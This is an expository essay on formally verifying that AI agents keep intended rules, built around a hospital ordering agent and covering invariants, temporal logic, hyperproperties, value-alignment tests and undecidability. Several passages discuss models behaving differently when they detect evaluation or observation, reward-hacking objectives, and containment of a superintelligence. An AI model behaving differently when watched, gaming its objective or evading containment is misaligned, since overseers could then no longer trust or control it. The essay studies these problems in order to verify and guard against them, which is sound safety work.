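# Proving that an AI system keeps its intended values: compositional, runtime and probabilistic verification

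## What a proof about an AI system consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Engineers use it for processor designs, compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic software, where a rare fault can do serious damage. Some AI safety researchers want to apply it to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. A system that behaves well in a demonstration can still go wrong later in a long run, on an unfamiliar input, alongside other software, or after an update. Alignment preservation means that a stated alignment property still holds in all these circumstances.

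Verification results have the form "if these assumptions hold, then every behaviour of this mathematical model satisfies this specification." The model describes the system and, where the specification concerns consequences, the system's surroundings as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a framework paper for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, calls the description of the surroundings a "world model". Without a world model, a proof can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, so it can't show that the system follows a rule against harming people, which concerns outcomes. The assumptions cover the conditions the model depends on, such as memory chips working correctly. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step of the argument.

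### The hospital agent

One example can illustrate most of the ideas. An AI agent, here a language model that calls software tools in a loop, places 200 orders a day for hospital supplies. It can act only through a fixed set of typed actions, meaning each has a name and arguments of fixed kinds: order this item in this quantity from this supplier, look up the stock of an item, send a note to a supplier. The ordering software, an ordinary program, either carries out or refuses each action. The hospital wants four rules to hold.

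- The spending rule: a day's spending never exceeds 10,000 dollars.
- The records rule: no patient record leaves the hospital.
- The stop rule: no order follows a stop command.
- The supply rule: the agent eventually orders every essential item that a ward requests.

In practice engineers would write these rules in a formal notation such as temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually".

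### Proof by invariant

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds for as long as the system runs. The toy program in UT Austin's *Lecture 3* sets x to 5 and then adds 1 forever. "x is at least 5" is an invariant of that program because it is true at the start and adding 1 never makes it false. The program never finishes, so nobody could prove this by running it to the end.

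The same argument works for the spending rule. Let L be the ledger total for the day and c the price of the next order. Suppose the ordering software places an order only if L + c ≤ 10,000, adds c to L after placing it, and resets L to zero at midnight.

- Start: L = 0, which is at most 10,000.
- Step: assume L ≤ 10,000. If the software refuses the order, L stays the same. If it places the order, the new total is L + c, which the software has just compared with the limit. A midnight reset gives zero.
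- Conclusion: L ≤ 10,000 after any number of steps.

The proof does not depend on how the agent chose its orders, so it still holds if the agent is confused or a malicious email has hijacked it.

However, the rule concerns A, the money that actually leaves the hospital's account, while the proof is about the ledger. A direct proof that A ≤ 10,000 fails at the second line. A state with A = 9,900 and L = 0 satisfies the condition, but the software then accepts an order for 500 dollars and A rises to 10,400. The system may be unable to reach that state, but the induction cannot exclude it. The lecture gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which x never equals 4, but a step from the unreachable value 3 would produce 4.

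The remedy is to prove a stronger condition that implies the original one. Here the stronger condition is that A ≤ L and L ≤ 10,000. Each order adds c to L and the supplier's actual charge to A, so both inequalities still hold after every step, provided that no supplier charges more than the recorded price and nobody else spends from the account. Those two provisos are now assumptions of the proof. Finding the right stronger condition is often the hard part, and it tends to reveal hidden assumptions like these.

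The stop rule and the records rule also forbid something, so invariants suit them too. The supply rule requires something to happen, whereas a system that did nothing would satisfy the other three. Proofs of such rules usually rely on a quantity that shrinks at every step until the required event occurs, such as the number of requests ahead of a given request in the queue.

### What testing can and cannot replace

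Testing runs the real system on selected cases. Even with only 50 items in the catalogue and one item per order, the agent can fill a day of 200 orders in 50^200 ways, a 340-digit number. Testers will see almost none of them. The invariant proof covers them all because it shows that an arbitrary step preserves the invariant.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that the classical approach to critical computer systems typically requires less than one failure in a billion demands, and they judge testing insufficient to show this. At 200 orders a day, the hospital agent would need about 13,700 years to place a billion orders. Test results also depend on assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention.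 This record supports a failure rate below roughly one per million miles only if conditions stay the same, and human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. An AI system may also recognise features of the test environment and behave differently there.

Unlike a proof, testing exercises the actual system, including the parts that nobody modelled. The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a data-compression program. AI agents had written both its code and its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of the theorems establishes that compressing and then decompressing any data below one gigabyte returns the original. The blogger had an AI model run the program on some 105 million malformed or unusual inputs. The tests found no memory faults in the proved code,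 a strong result for the proofs, but they did find two bugs in code the proofs did not cover: a crash in the part that reads archive files, and a memory overflow in the runtime library on which compiled Lean programs depend.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it certifies every system that meets it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. An incomplete verifier might force the hospital's engineers to rewrite ordering software that was already correct, while an unsound one could certify software that overspends.

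Much of the engineering effort therefore goes into checking the verifiers' results. Many verifiers produce a logical formula that describes a violation and pass it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds such values, anyone can inspect the violation. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no violation exists and leaves nothing to inspect, so a solver can also produce a certificate, an object that a small program can check and that implies the claim.

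*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a small example of a certificate, which proves that no assignment of true or false to x and y satisfies all four of these conditions: (1) x or y, (2) x or not y, (3) not x or y, (4) not x or not y. The first step derives x from conditions 1 and 2, because if x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would then fail. The second step combines x with conditions 3 and 4 to reach a contradiction, because condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 then fails. Since the certificate lists which conditions to combine at each step, the checker doesn't need to search, and it is small enough to be verified itself. The checker may reject a correct certificate, which reduces coverage but does not affect soundness.

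The precaution is worth taking. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, including the widely used solver z3. In July 2026 Lean (2026) announced a repair to its kernel, the core program that checks every Lean proof, because a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the fault. But Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the kernel fault, showed that a single proof could exploit both that fault and a different, recently repaired fault in nanoda. A second checker therefore helps a good deal if users keep both checkers up to date.

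Verifiers for neural networks need the same scrutiny. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes SoundnessBench, a set of small networks and specifications, some of which have planted violations that are hard for standard search methods to find. A verifier that certifies a case with a planted violation is unsound.

The trusted base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. It includes the checker, though that is seldom the largest worry. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with some of the most thorough proofs in existence. Its page *What the Proofs Assume* lists a trusted base that includes about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on one type of processor, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as its makers describe. The proof does not cover a cosmic ray flipping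 a bit in memory. The page advises anyone uneasy about the proof to worry about these assumptions first.

The biggest decision about an AI agent's trusted base is whether to include the AI model. Moon and Varshney (2026) leave it out in *Containment Verification*. Their proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any typed action, and shows that the surrounding software enforces the policy in every case. The trusted base still includes the policy, the definitions that link the abstract description to the running program, the verification tools, a small piece of connecting code, and the claim that every external effect passes through the typed actions. The invariant proof for the spending rule has the same design.

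Bloomfield and Rushby also want simpler, well-understood components to guard the AI. They think the AI components themselves cannot yet be understood well enough to assure them, and they regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative. The disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also accepts a guarantee for a system whose AI component remains opaque. Both approaches still need a usable description of the world. This is easier to provide for the hospital agent, whose world consists largely of prices, orders and messages, than for a self-driving car, whose guard has to recognise pedestrians and may need AI to do it.

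*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) splits the gap between a model and the world into two conditions. Fidelity requires the recorded state to remain a valid description of the world as the system runs. Adequacy requires that any world which fits a rule-abiding record is safe in the intended sense. For the spending rule, fidelity is the condition A ≤ L, and a supplier who adds an unrecorded delivery fee breaks it. Adequacy then follows by arithmetic. For the records rule, adequacy is much less obvious, because someone has to decide whether a note reading "the patient in bed 12 needs a larger size" counts as a patient record.

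The model can also misdescribe the AI system. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines verifiers that analyse an idealised, full-precision version of a neural network, although the deployed version computes slightly differently. The paper uses this difference to construct networks that provably mislead every sound verifier its authors know of. A proof that the idealised network has a property can therefore be correct even when the deployed network violates that property.

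### Four senses of preservation

"The agent keeps its rules" can mean four things, and a proof of one does not supply the others.

- Through one run, the rule holds after the two-hundredth order as it did before the first. Invariants address this in advance, and monitors, programs that check each action as it occurs, address it during the run.
- Over all inputs, the rule holds whatever a ward's request or a supplier's reply contains. The methods here are neural-network verifiers that reason about whole sets of inputs at once, and proofs that allow the model to emit any action.
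- In combination with other systems, the rule holds when the agent shares a budget or a database with other programs. Engineers address this with contracts, in which each component guarantees one property as long as its surroundings satisfy another.
- After a change to the system, the rule holds for the new model, the new tool or the new supplier list. The methods are a fresh proof, or a refinement proof showing that everything the new version does was already permissible under the old description.

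Combination needs separate treatment because failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that each work correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2008 banking collapse.

All four senses concern behaviour, so a proof in any of them does not establish the system's inner goals. Test results cannot establish those goals either. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats two hypotheses about a model's values as indistinguishable under a test if both predict the same distribution of observations. He proves that a finite set of tests cannot single out one hypothesis when the model can condition its behaviour on signs of being evaluated. To illustrate this, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt carried explicit signs of evaluation and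 to behave differently when equivalent prompts lacked them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains why behaviour and inner goals might differ even if nobody designed the system that way, since compliance may be useful to a system with misaligned objectives.

A proof that covers every possible action avoids the limits of finite testing, but like testing, it doesn't establish what the agent's goals are. If the ordering software blocks every route by which a patient record could leave, the same proof covers a hospital agent that is indifferent to records and one that would sell them if it could. This is a strength for the records rule, because nobody has to find out which kind of agent the hospital bought. The proof gives no assurance about matters outside the rules, such as whether the agent's stock reports are truthful,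 and Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness from what their method can prove. If the hospital later gives the agent an unrestricted email account, the proof no longer applies, and an agent that wanted to sell records could then send them out.

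## Stating what must be preserved

A proof covers only what its specification states, so the hospital has to turn its four rules into formulas before anyone can prove that the system follows them. Writing the formulas exposes gaps in the English wording, even in rules that look simple.

### The hospital rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs, the sequences of states that a system can pass through. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a program that sets x to 1, then either adds or subtracts 1, and then sets x to 10. The program has two runs, (1, 2, 10) and (1, 0, 10), and it satisfies an LTL formula if both runs do.

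The hospital's formulas use a few statements that are true or false in each state. "Leak" is true when a patient record leaves the hospital, "stop" when someone gives a stop command, and "order" when the agent places an order. For each essential item i, "request(i)" is true when a ward requests the item and "order(i)" when the agent orders it. As before, A is the money that has actually left the account that day. ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and p → q means "if p, then q". G p means that p is true now and in every later state, and F p means that p is true now or in some later state.

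| Rule | Formula | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | G (A ≤ 10,000) | safety |
| Records | G ¬leak | safety |
| Stop | G (stop → G ¬order) | safety |
| Supply | G (request(i) → F order(i)), for every essential item i | liveness |

The last column uses the definitions from Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), which treats a property as a set of infinite runs and extends any run that ends by repeating its final state forever. In a safety property, every violating run has a finite opening part after which the property is violated however the run continues. Once A reaches 10,400 dollars, nothing the agent does later will make that run satisfy the spending rule. In a liveness property, every finite opening part has some continuation that satisfies the property. Even if a ward has waited a year for saline, the agent can still order it tomorrow, so no finite record can show that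 the supply rule was violated.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property P of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Call an opening part of a run "fatal" if no continuation satisfies P. The safety property contains every run with no fatal opening part. The liveness property contains every run that satisfies P or has a fatal opening part. A run that belongs to both must satisfy P. The second set is a liveness property because any opening part either has a continuation that satisfies P or is fatal, in which case all its continuations belong to the set. Engineers can therefore split any requirement on single runs into one part they prove with an invariant and another they prove with a progress argument.

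As written, the stop rule forbids the agent from ever ordering again after one stop command, even if the hospital restarts it the next morning. To allow restarts, the hospital needs another symbol, W, for "weak until". The formula p W q means that p stays true until q first becomes true, or forever if q never does. The repaired rule is G (stop → (¬order W restart)).

The supply rule is too loose. If ten wards request gloves in the morning and the agent orders one box in the afternoon, that order follows all ten requests, so the formula holds. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, avoid this problem by defining guaranteed service to require a response to each particular request. The hospital could do the same by numbering its requests.

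The supply rule also sets no deadline. Suppose the wards request essential items worth 12,000 dollars a day, and the agent works through the requests in order, spending 10,000 dollars a day. The agent eventually orders every item, so the spending and supply rules both hold. But the backlog grows by 2,000 dollars a day, and a request from day 100 waits until about day 120. A better rule for the hospital would be "The agent orders each item within 24 hours of the request." This is a safety property, since a record of 24 hours without an order is enough to show a violation.

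### Required and permitted behaviour

An agent that does nothing satisfies the spending, records and stop rules. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, a paper whose main theorem combines proofs about components, rules out such an agent by bounding behaviour from both sides:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

The symbol ⊆ means "lies inside". L_system is the set of behaviours the system can produce, L_max the set it is allowed to produce, and L_min the set it must be able to produce. The hospital would include in L_min a run in which a ward requests saline and the agent orders it. An agent that refuses every task cannot produce that run, so it fails the lower bound.

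The lower bound requires only that the run be possible. An agent that orders saline on some days and ignores the request on others still meets this bound, so Gopinath uses separate progress conditions, such as the supply rule, to require timely and reliable service. Those conditions need assumptions about the agent's surroundings, because the agent cannot order saline that no supplier has.

The two bounds can also contradict each other. L_min has to lie inside L_max, because no system can satisfy both if one requires what the other forbids. The hospital's original rules have this fault. If someone gives a stop command while a request is waiting, the supply rule requires an order that the stop rule forbids. The supply rule also conflicts with the spending rule when an essential item costs 12,000 dollars.

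One repair for the stop command is G (request(i) → F (order(i) ∨ halted)), where "halted" is true from a stop command until the restart. This removes the contradiction, but after a stop command the agent no longer has to fulfil any request that was waiting at that moment, even after the restart. The hospital could make wards resubmit their requests, or require the agent to resume them. A solver can find such conflicts, but somebody at the hospital has to decide how to resolve them. Gopinath likewise leaves the choice of legitimate bounds to people and institutions.

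### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the hospital wants the agent to act the same whether or not anyone is watching. On a watched day, the agent buys from the cheapest supplier. On an unwatched day, with the same requests and prices, it buys from a more expensive one. Both runs can satisfy all four rules. The fault is the difference between the runs, but an LTL formula applies to only one run at a time.

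Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this sort a hyperproperty. It is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all its possible runs, whereas an ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs. Their leading example is noninterference, a computer security rule that commands from users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. In the hospital's case, the signs that someone is watching correspond to the high-clearance commands, and the agent's actions correspond to what low-clearance users observe.

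*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which extends LTL with statements about several runs at once. The phrase "for every run π" becomes ∀π, and the hospital's rule becomes:

∀π ∀π′. (act(π) = act(π′)) W (in(π) ≠ in(π′))

Here act(π) is the agent's action at each step of run π, and in(π) is its ordinary input at that step: requests, stock levels, prices and messages. The formula requires the actions in any two runs to agree for as long as the ordinary inputs agree. Signs that the agent is being watched are not ordinary inputs, so a difference in them does not permit different actions. The formula compares runs step by step because an agent that ordered differently when unwatched would get different replies from suppliers. If the formula required equal actions only when the inputs agreed from beginning to end, those replies would make the inputs differ, and the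 formula would allow the different orders.

The small Llama model that Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned to respond to signs of evaluation would break this rule. So would many systems that don't respond to such signs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. One option is to treat the random numbers as another input and use the same numbers in both runs. Another is generalised noninterference, a version for systems whose behaviour can vary, which would require only that the same actions be possible on watched and unwatched days. This is lenient enough that an agent would pass even if it chose the more expensive supplier on 1% of watched days and 90% of unwatched days.

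Deciding what counts as a sign that the system is being watched is probably harder than either repair. If test requests are worded differently from real ones, the ordinary inputs differ, so the formula places no constraint on the system. The hospital would need to list which differences between inputs should not matter, and an AI system may detect a difference that nobody listed.

Hyperproperties also complicate updates. A refinement adds no new behaviour, so it never breaks an ordinary property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a hyperproperty. Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a refinement that always outputs the secret bit reveals it. Refinement preserves the HyperLTL formula above, because removing runs cannot create a new pair that disagrees, but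 it may break generalised noninterference.

Any HyperLTL formula can in principle be checked automatically against a finite model, because HyperLTL model checking is decidable. However, HyperLTL cannot express every hyperproperty (*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, 2025).

### Specifying values through rewards

The formulas so far concern particular events. A hospital might want something broader, such as an agent that weighs cost against shortages the way the hospital does. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a "driver's test" that could verify whether any agent shares such values by asking it a few questions.

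They work in a Markov decision process, a model with states, choices and a probability for each outcome of a choice. The human's values are a reward function R, which gives each state a number. The robot's policy π′ is its rule for choosing actions. The policy is ε-value aligned if, for every state s,

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε

V^π′(s) is the expected total reward, under the human's reward function, from following the robot's policy starting in state s, with later rewards counting for less. V*(s) is the highest expected total that any policy could achieve from s. So ε limits how much the human loses by leaving the decisions to the robot, and alignment is exact when ε is zero. The robot's reward function need not match the human's, since many different reward functions lead to the same choices.

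An exact test exists under strong conditions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always takes an action that maximises its own expected reward. Its reward and the human's must be weighted sums of the same features. The tester must know the human's reward and be able to obtain the robot's weights, samples of its rewards, its estimates of future reward, or its preferences between courses of action.

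Suppose the hospital's features are the number of shortages and the hundreds of dollars spent, with weights of −50 and −1. A 2,000-dollar emergency order that prevents a shortage scores −20, and letting the shortage happen scores −50, so the hospital prefers the order. An agent with weights of −10 and −1 scores the order −20 and the shortage −10, so it prefers the shortage. A single question about this choice detects the mismatch. An agent with weights of −500 and −10 correctly passes the test, because its weights are the hospital's multiplied by ten. An agent with weights of zero must fail, because it is indifferent between all outcomes and could rationally choose any action.

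The full test repeats this comparison in every state, pairing each action that is best for the human with each worse action and checking that the robot's weights rank the two in the same order, with no ties. If they always do, any action that is best by the robot's weights is also best for the human. Many of the comparisons are redundant, so the final test can be very short.

In one gridworld, a small map of coloured squares, Brown and colleagues gave the green goal a reward of 50, each white square −1 and each blue water square −50. Two questions were enough to test any rational robot: would it rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and would it rather cross white squares than water? On a range of random grids, tests that used weights or preferences made no errors. The researchers also tried a driving simulation in which the tester had to infer the human's values from preferences.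 With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study, a test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

If the tester can only watch a robot act, no finite number of observations gives an exact answer. A robot that moves at random might choose correctly every time. If each question has four possible moves and only one is correct, that robot passes a ten-question test about once in a million attempts.

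The hospital's agent probably does not meet the conditions for the exact test. There is no reason to expect a language model to maximise a fixed weighted sum of features that the hospital also uses. The theorem also assumes that the robot's answers reveal its real preferences, which is uncertain when a system may behave differently under evaluation. The definition of alignment is still useful, because it makes the size of the loss part of the specification.

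*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) scores rules of conduct instead of agents. A rule's score for a value is the average change in how well the world satisfies that value, over every step of every possible path. In the paper's example, "always drive slowly" scores 0 for safety and "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. An average is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, and the formula treats all paths as equally likely. Barez and Torr acknowledge that they have not tested the formula empirically and that it does not account for changes in people's values.

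### Testing the objective instead of the agent

Training can produce many different agents from the same objective, so one might ask whether the objective itself is safe to maximise. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, address this question with an alignment verifier, a function that takes a whole sequence of states and returns 1 if it is in line with human interests and 0 otherwise. A policy is δ-aligned if the verifier returns 1 for a random run of the policy with probability at least 1 − δ. An objective is (ε, δ)-aligned if every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum is δ-aligned.

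A hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars illustrates the danger. The designers penalise accidents, driving below the legal speed, and jerky movement, which sounds reasonable. After some time on the road, all the cars stop and the confused passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed, with no passengers to disturb them. They earn a nearly perfect reward, though any human observer would give the run a 0.

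Nobody knows how to write the verifier as a program, so designers can't simply subtract a huge penalty whenever it returns 0. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead have human judges inspect runs from a simulator. If the judges approve m random runs and reject none, where m is at least ln(1/ν)/δ, the policy is δ-aligned with confidence 1 − ν. This is because a policy whose runs are bad more than a fraction δ of the time would produce m good runs in a row with probability below (1 − δ)^m, which is at most e^(−δm). To show with 99% confidence that at most one simulated day in 1,000 goes wrong, the hospital's judges would have to approve 4,606 days.

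That calculation assumes that the judges recognise bad runs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that this holds in general. They imagine a chatbot whose goal is to make people happy. It finds that people are happier when they are less intelligent, and slowly makes them less intelligent. The simulator has no variable for intelligence, so the judges see only happy people. Hospital judges who read order logs could likewise miss a gradual switch to gloves that tear.

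### Whether human values give a target

Brown and colleagues take the human's reward as given, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do the same with the verifier's judgements. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that human values do not provide a single, stable target for such definitions. People disagree about what the target should be, and one person's instructions, intentions and interests can conflict. Even once people choose a target, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and the consequences of an action may depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction.

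Values also change, and AI systems may change them. If the hospital's agent buys cheap gloves for long enough, the nurses may start to see them as normal. They would then rate the agent's choices more highly in a later survey, although the agent has not improved.

Großmann also rejects judging alignment by results. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Given what people knew and intended at the time, it would have counted as aligned. If Transformers later caused severe harm, judging by results would mean reclassifying the system as misaligned decades afterwards. A specification therefore has to exist before the behaviour it is used to judge.

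The main reply is that a target does not have to be the one true set of values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, extend this, arguing that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes. They consider "human intentions" and "helpful, honest and harmless" inadequate as targets because both give too little guidance when an AI system affects several parties, and neither addresses the need to justify the system's conduct to those parties.

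One candidate for a fair process is the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* applies it to principles for AI. At the hospital, staff could choose a rule for sharing scarce supplies before they learned which ward they would work on. In an account for Nautilus, the researchers report testing the thought experiment in five studies with 2,508 participants.

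Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct value system, but replies that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Schuster and Kilov (2025) give some support to this worry in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. They argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written constitution all fail to give morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy. Agreeing on principles would also not be enough, because, as *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues, general principles do not determine their own application to particular cases. For example, people who all want to protect privacy may disagree over the note about the patient in bed 12.

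Großmann's objection is a good reason to distrust any proof that a system is simply "aligned with human values". It is much weaker against the spending rule, and he accepts that AI systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Moving the problem to a fair process also makes it easier, since people who disagree about values can often agree on a procedure. This reply looks weakest on changing values. A fair process can be repeated every year, but if the AI system has influenced the participants in the meantime, the new principles will reflect that influence.

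### Checking a specification

A system can be proved to meet a specification that is itself wrong, so the specification needs checking too. One common fault is vacuity, in which a rule holds only because the situation it covers never arises. Alpern and Schneider note that a rule of the form "every event of one type leads to an event of another" holds on a run where neither event occurs. If the ordering software records stop commands under a name that the formula does not use, "stop" is never true and the stop rule holds whatever the agent does. To test for this, an engineer can use the verifier to try to prove G ¬stop. If the proof succeeds, the model contains no stop commands, and the engineer can learn nothing from the proof of the stop rule about how the agent responds to them.

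Contradictory assumptions cause a more general form of the same fault, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The engineer can guard against this by asking for a witness, which is an example run that meets all the assumptions and includes the events of interest. In one such run, a ward requests saline, the agent orders it, someone gives a stop command, and the agent stops ordering.

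The hospital should also collect runs that everyone agrees are bad and confirm that the specification rejects them. The original four rules allow all of these:

| Bad run | Why the rules allow it | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent spends 10,000 dollars just before midnight and another 10,000 just after. | The day's total resets at midnight. | Limit spending over any 24 hours. |
| The agent orders saline, then sends a note asking the supplier to cancel. | The order did occur. | Require delivery, and add assumptions about suppliers. |
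| The agent spends 9,000 dollars a day on office chairs while wards wait for gloves. | The supply rule has no deadline. | Set a deadline for essential items. |
| A note to a supplier gives a patient's bed number and diagnosis. | "Leak" covers only files from the records system. | Widen the definition of "leak". |

The collection of runs used to test a specification should include good runs as well as bad ones, since a specification that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of bad runs. A specification that handles every listed run correctly may still fail on a run that nobody thought of.

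People the agent affects will probably think of other cases. Nurses, patients and finance staff can judge an account of a day's orders more easily than a formula, and preference questions like those of Brown and colleagues suit them well. If a nurse would pay 2,000 dollars to prevent a shortage and a finance officer would not, the hospital needs to settle that disagreement before anyone sets the weights. Reviewers can also point out what the records omit. For example, a nurse may know that the new gloves tear, even if the order log has no field for it.

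Because people's views change, the hospital will need to repeat the review and date each version of the rules. Gopinath adds that revising a bound does not undo an earlier violation, so the hospital should judge each order by the version in force when the agent placed it.

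## What no verification procedure can do

Even with its rules written as formulas, the hospital cannot have a universal verifier, a program that takes any AI system and any rule and always determines, correctly and quickly, whether the system can ever break the rule. Several proofs establish this. Each relies on particular demands on the verifier, so the hospital can also learn from them which demand to drop.

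### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could, and call it H. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "loops". When D runs on its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

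Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property that depends only on what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The records rule is such a property. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, because that depends on the program's text, and a verifier can count the lines.

To see why no verifier can decide the records rule for all programs, take any program P and any input w, and build a new program with two steps:

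1. Run P on w, with no contact with the outside world.
2. Send out a patient record.

The new program breaks the records rule exactly when P halts on w. A verifier that correctly classified every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

For other properties, only step 2 changes. A program that runs forever and does nothing obeys the records rule, so step 2 must break that rule. The same program breaks the supply rule, so step 2 must instead run a program that obeys it.

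*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version closer to AI, in which a hypothetical model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on its own code. The model misbehaves if the verifier certifies it and behaves well if the verifier rejects it.

The theorem allows a verifier that is sound but incomplete. Testers can also eventually find any violation by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer, but they can never confirm this way that there is none.

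### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They divide containment into deciding whether a program will harm people, given the state of the world, and letting it run only if it won't. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people, much like the two-step program above. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, including this one, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

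Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied the following month in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept the theorem but point out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The researchers add that engineers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary subroutines.

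The point about particular programs is correct. Even Großmann, who thinks general alignment guarantees are unattainable, accepts that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The suggestion about subroutines is less reassuring, because Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that problems such as epidemics and climate change are too broad for a restricted class of programs. Some AI agents also write and run their own code, which makes them hard to keep to a fixed set of subroutines.

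The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues also does not exclude controls that block too much. They define containment as blocking the AI when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise, which requires classifying every case exactly. The hospital's ordering software avoids this by refusing every order over the limit, harmful or not. Its proof would cover even a superintelligence running arbitrary code, as long as orders are the only route to the money.

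Alfonseca and colleagues also use "busy beavers" to illustrate the difficulty. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a fixed table of rules and an unlimited tape. Among machines with a given number of internal states, a busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on its tape before halting. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. When the paper appeared, the five-state case was still unsolved, with about 40 machines that nobody had proved to run forever.

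An online collaboration has since settled that case, even though no method can decide halting for every machine. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) establishes whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, and the proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument. Automatic methods handled all but 13 machines. Almost all of these methods find a set of configurations that contains every configuration the machine visits, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it, so membership of the set is an invariant. The last 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters a repeating loop.

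It can still be hard or impossible to prove what a particular program does. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving that it never halts means proving that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms.

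CSER's analogy therefore needs a qualification. Some true statements about particular programs have no proof in a given system of axioms, but engineers can choose which program to write. The ordering software adds prices and compares the total with a limit, so it doesn't need to search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture.

### Systems that always halt

The problem arises from programs that may run forever, so Melo and colleagues propose building only AI systems that are sure to halt. A feedforward neural network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, so it does the same amount of computation every time. If its input has L bits, a verifier can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and pass each output to a "judge" function that approves or rejects it. An agent puts the model in a loop that could go on forever, so they would add a counter that forces the system into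 a final state after a set number of steps.

Safety can be undecidable even for a program that always halts. For example, a program could take a number n, run P on w for n steps, and send out a patient record if P has finished by then. This program halts on every input, but it leaks a record for some n exactly when P halts on w. A verifier that could decide whether such a program is safe for every n would again solve the halting problem. The exhaustive check works because the programs it covers always halt and their inputs have a fixed length.

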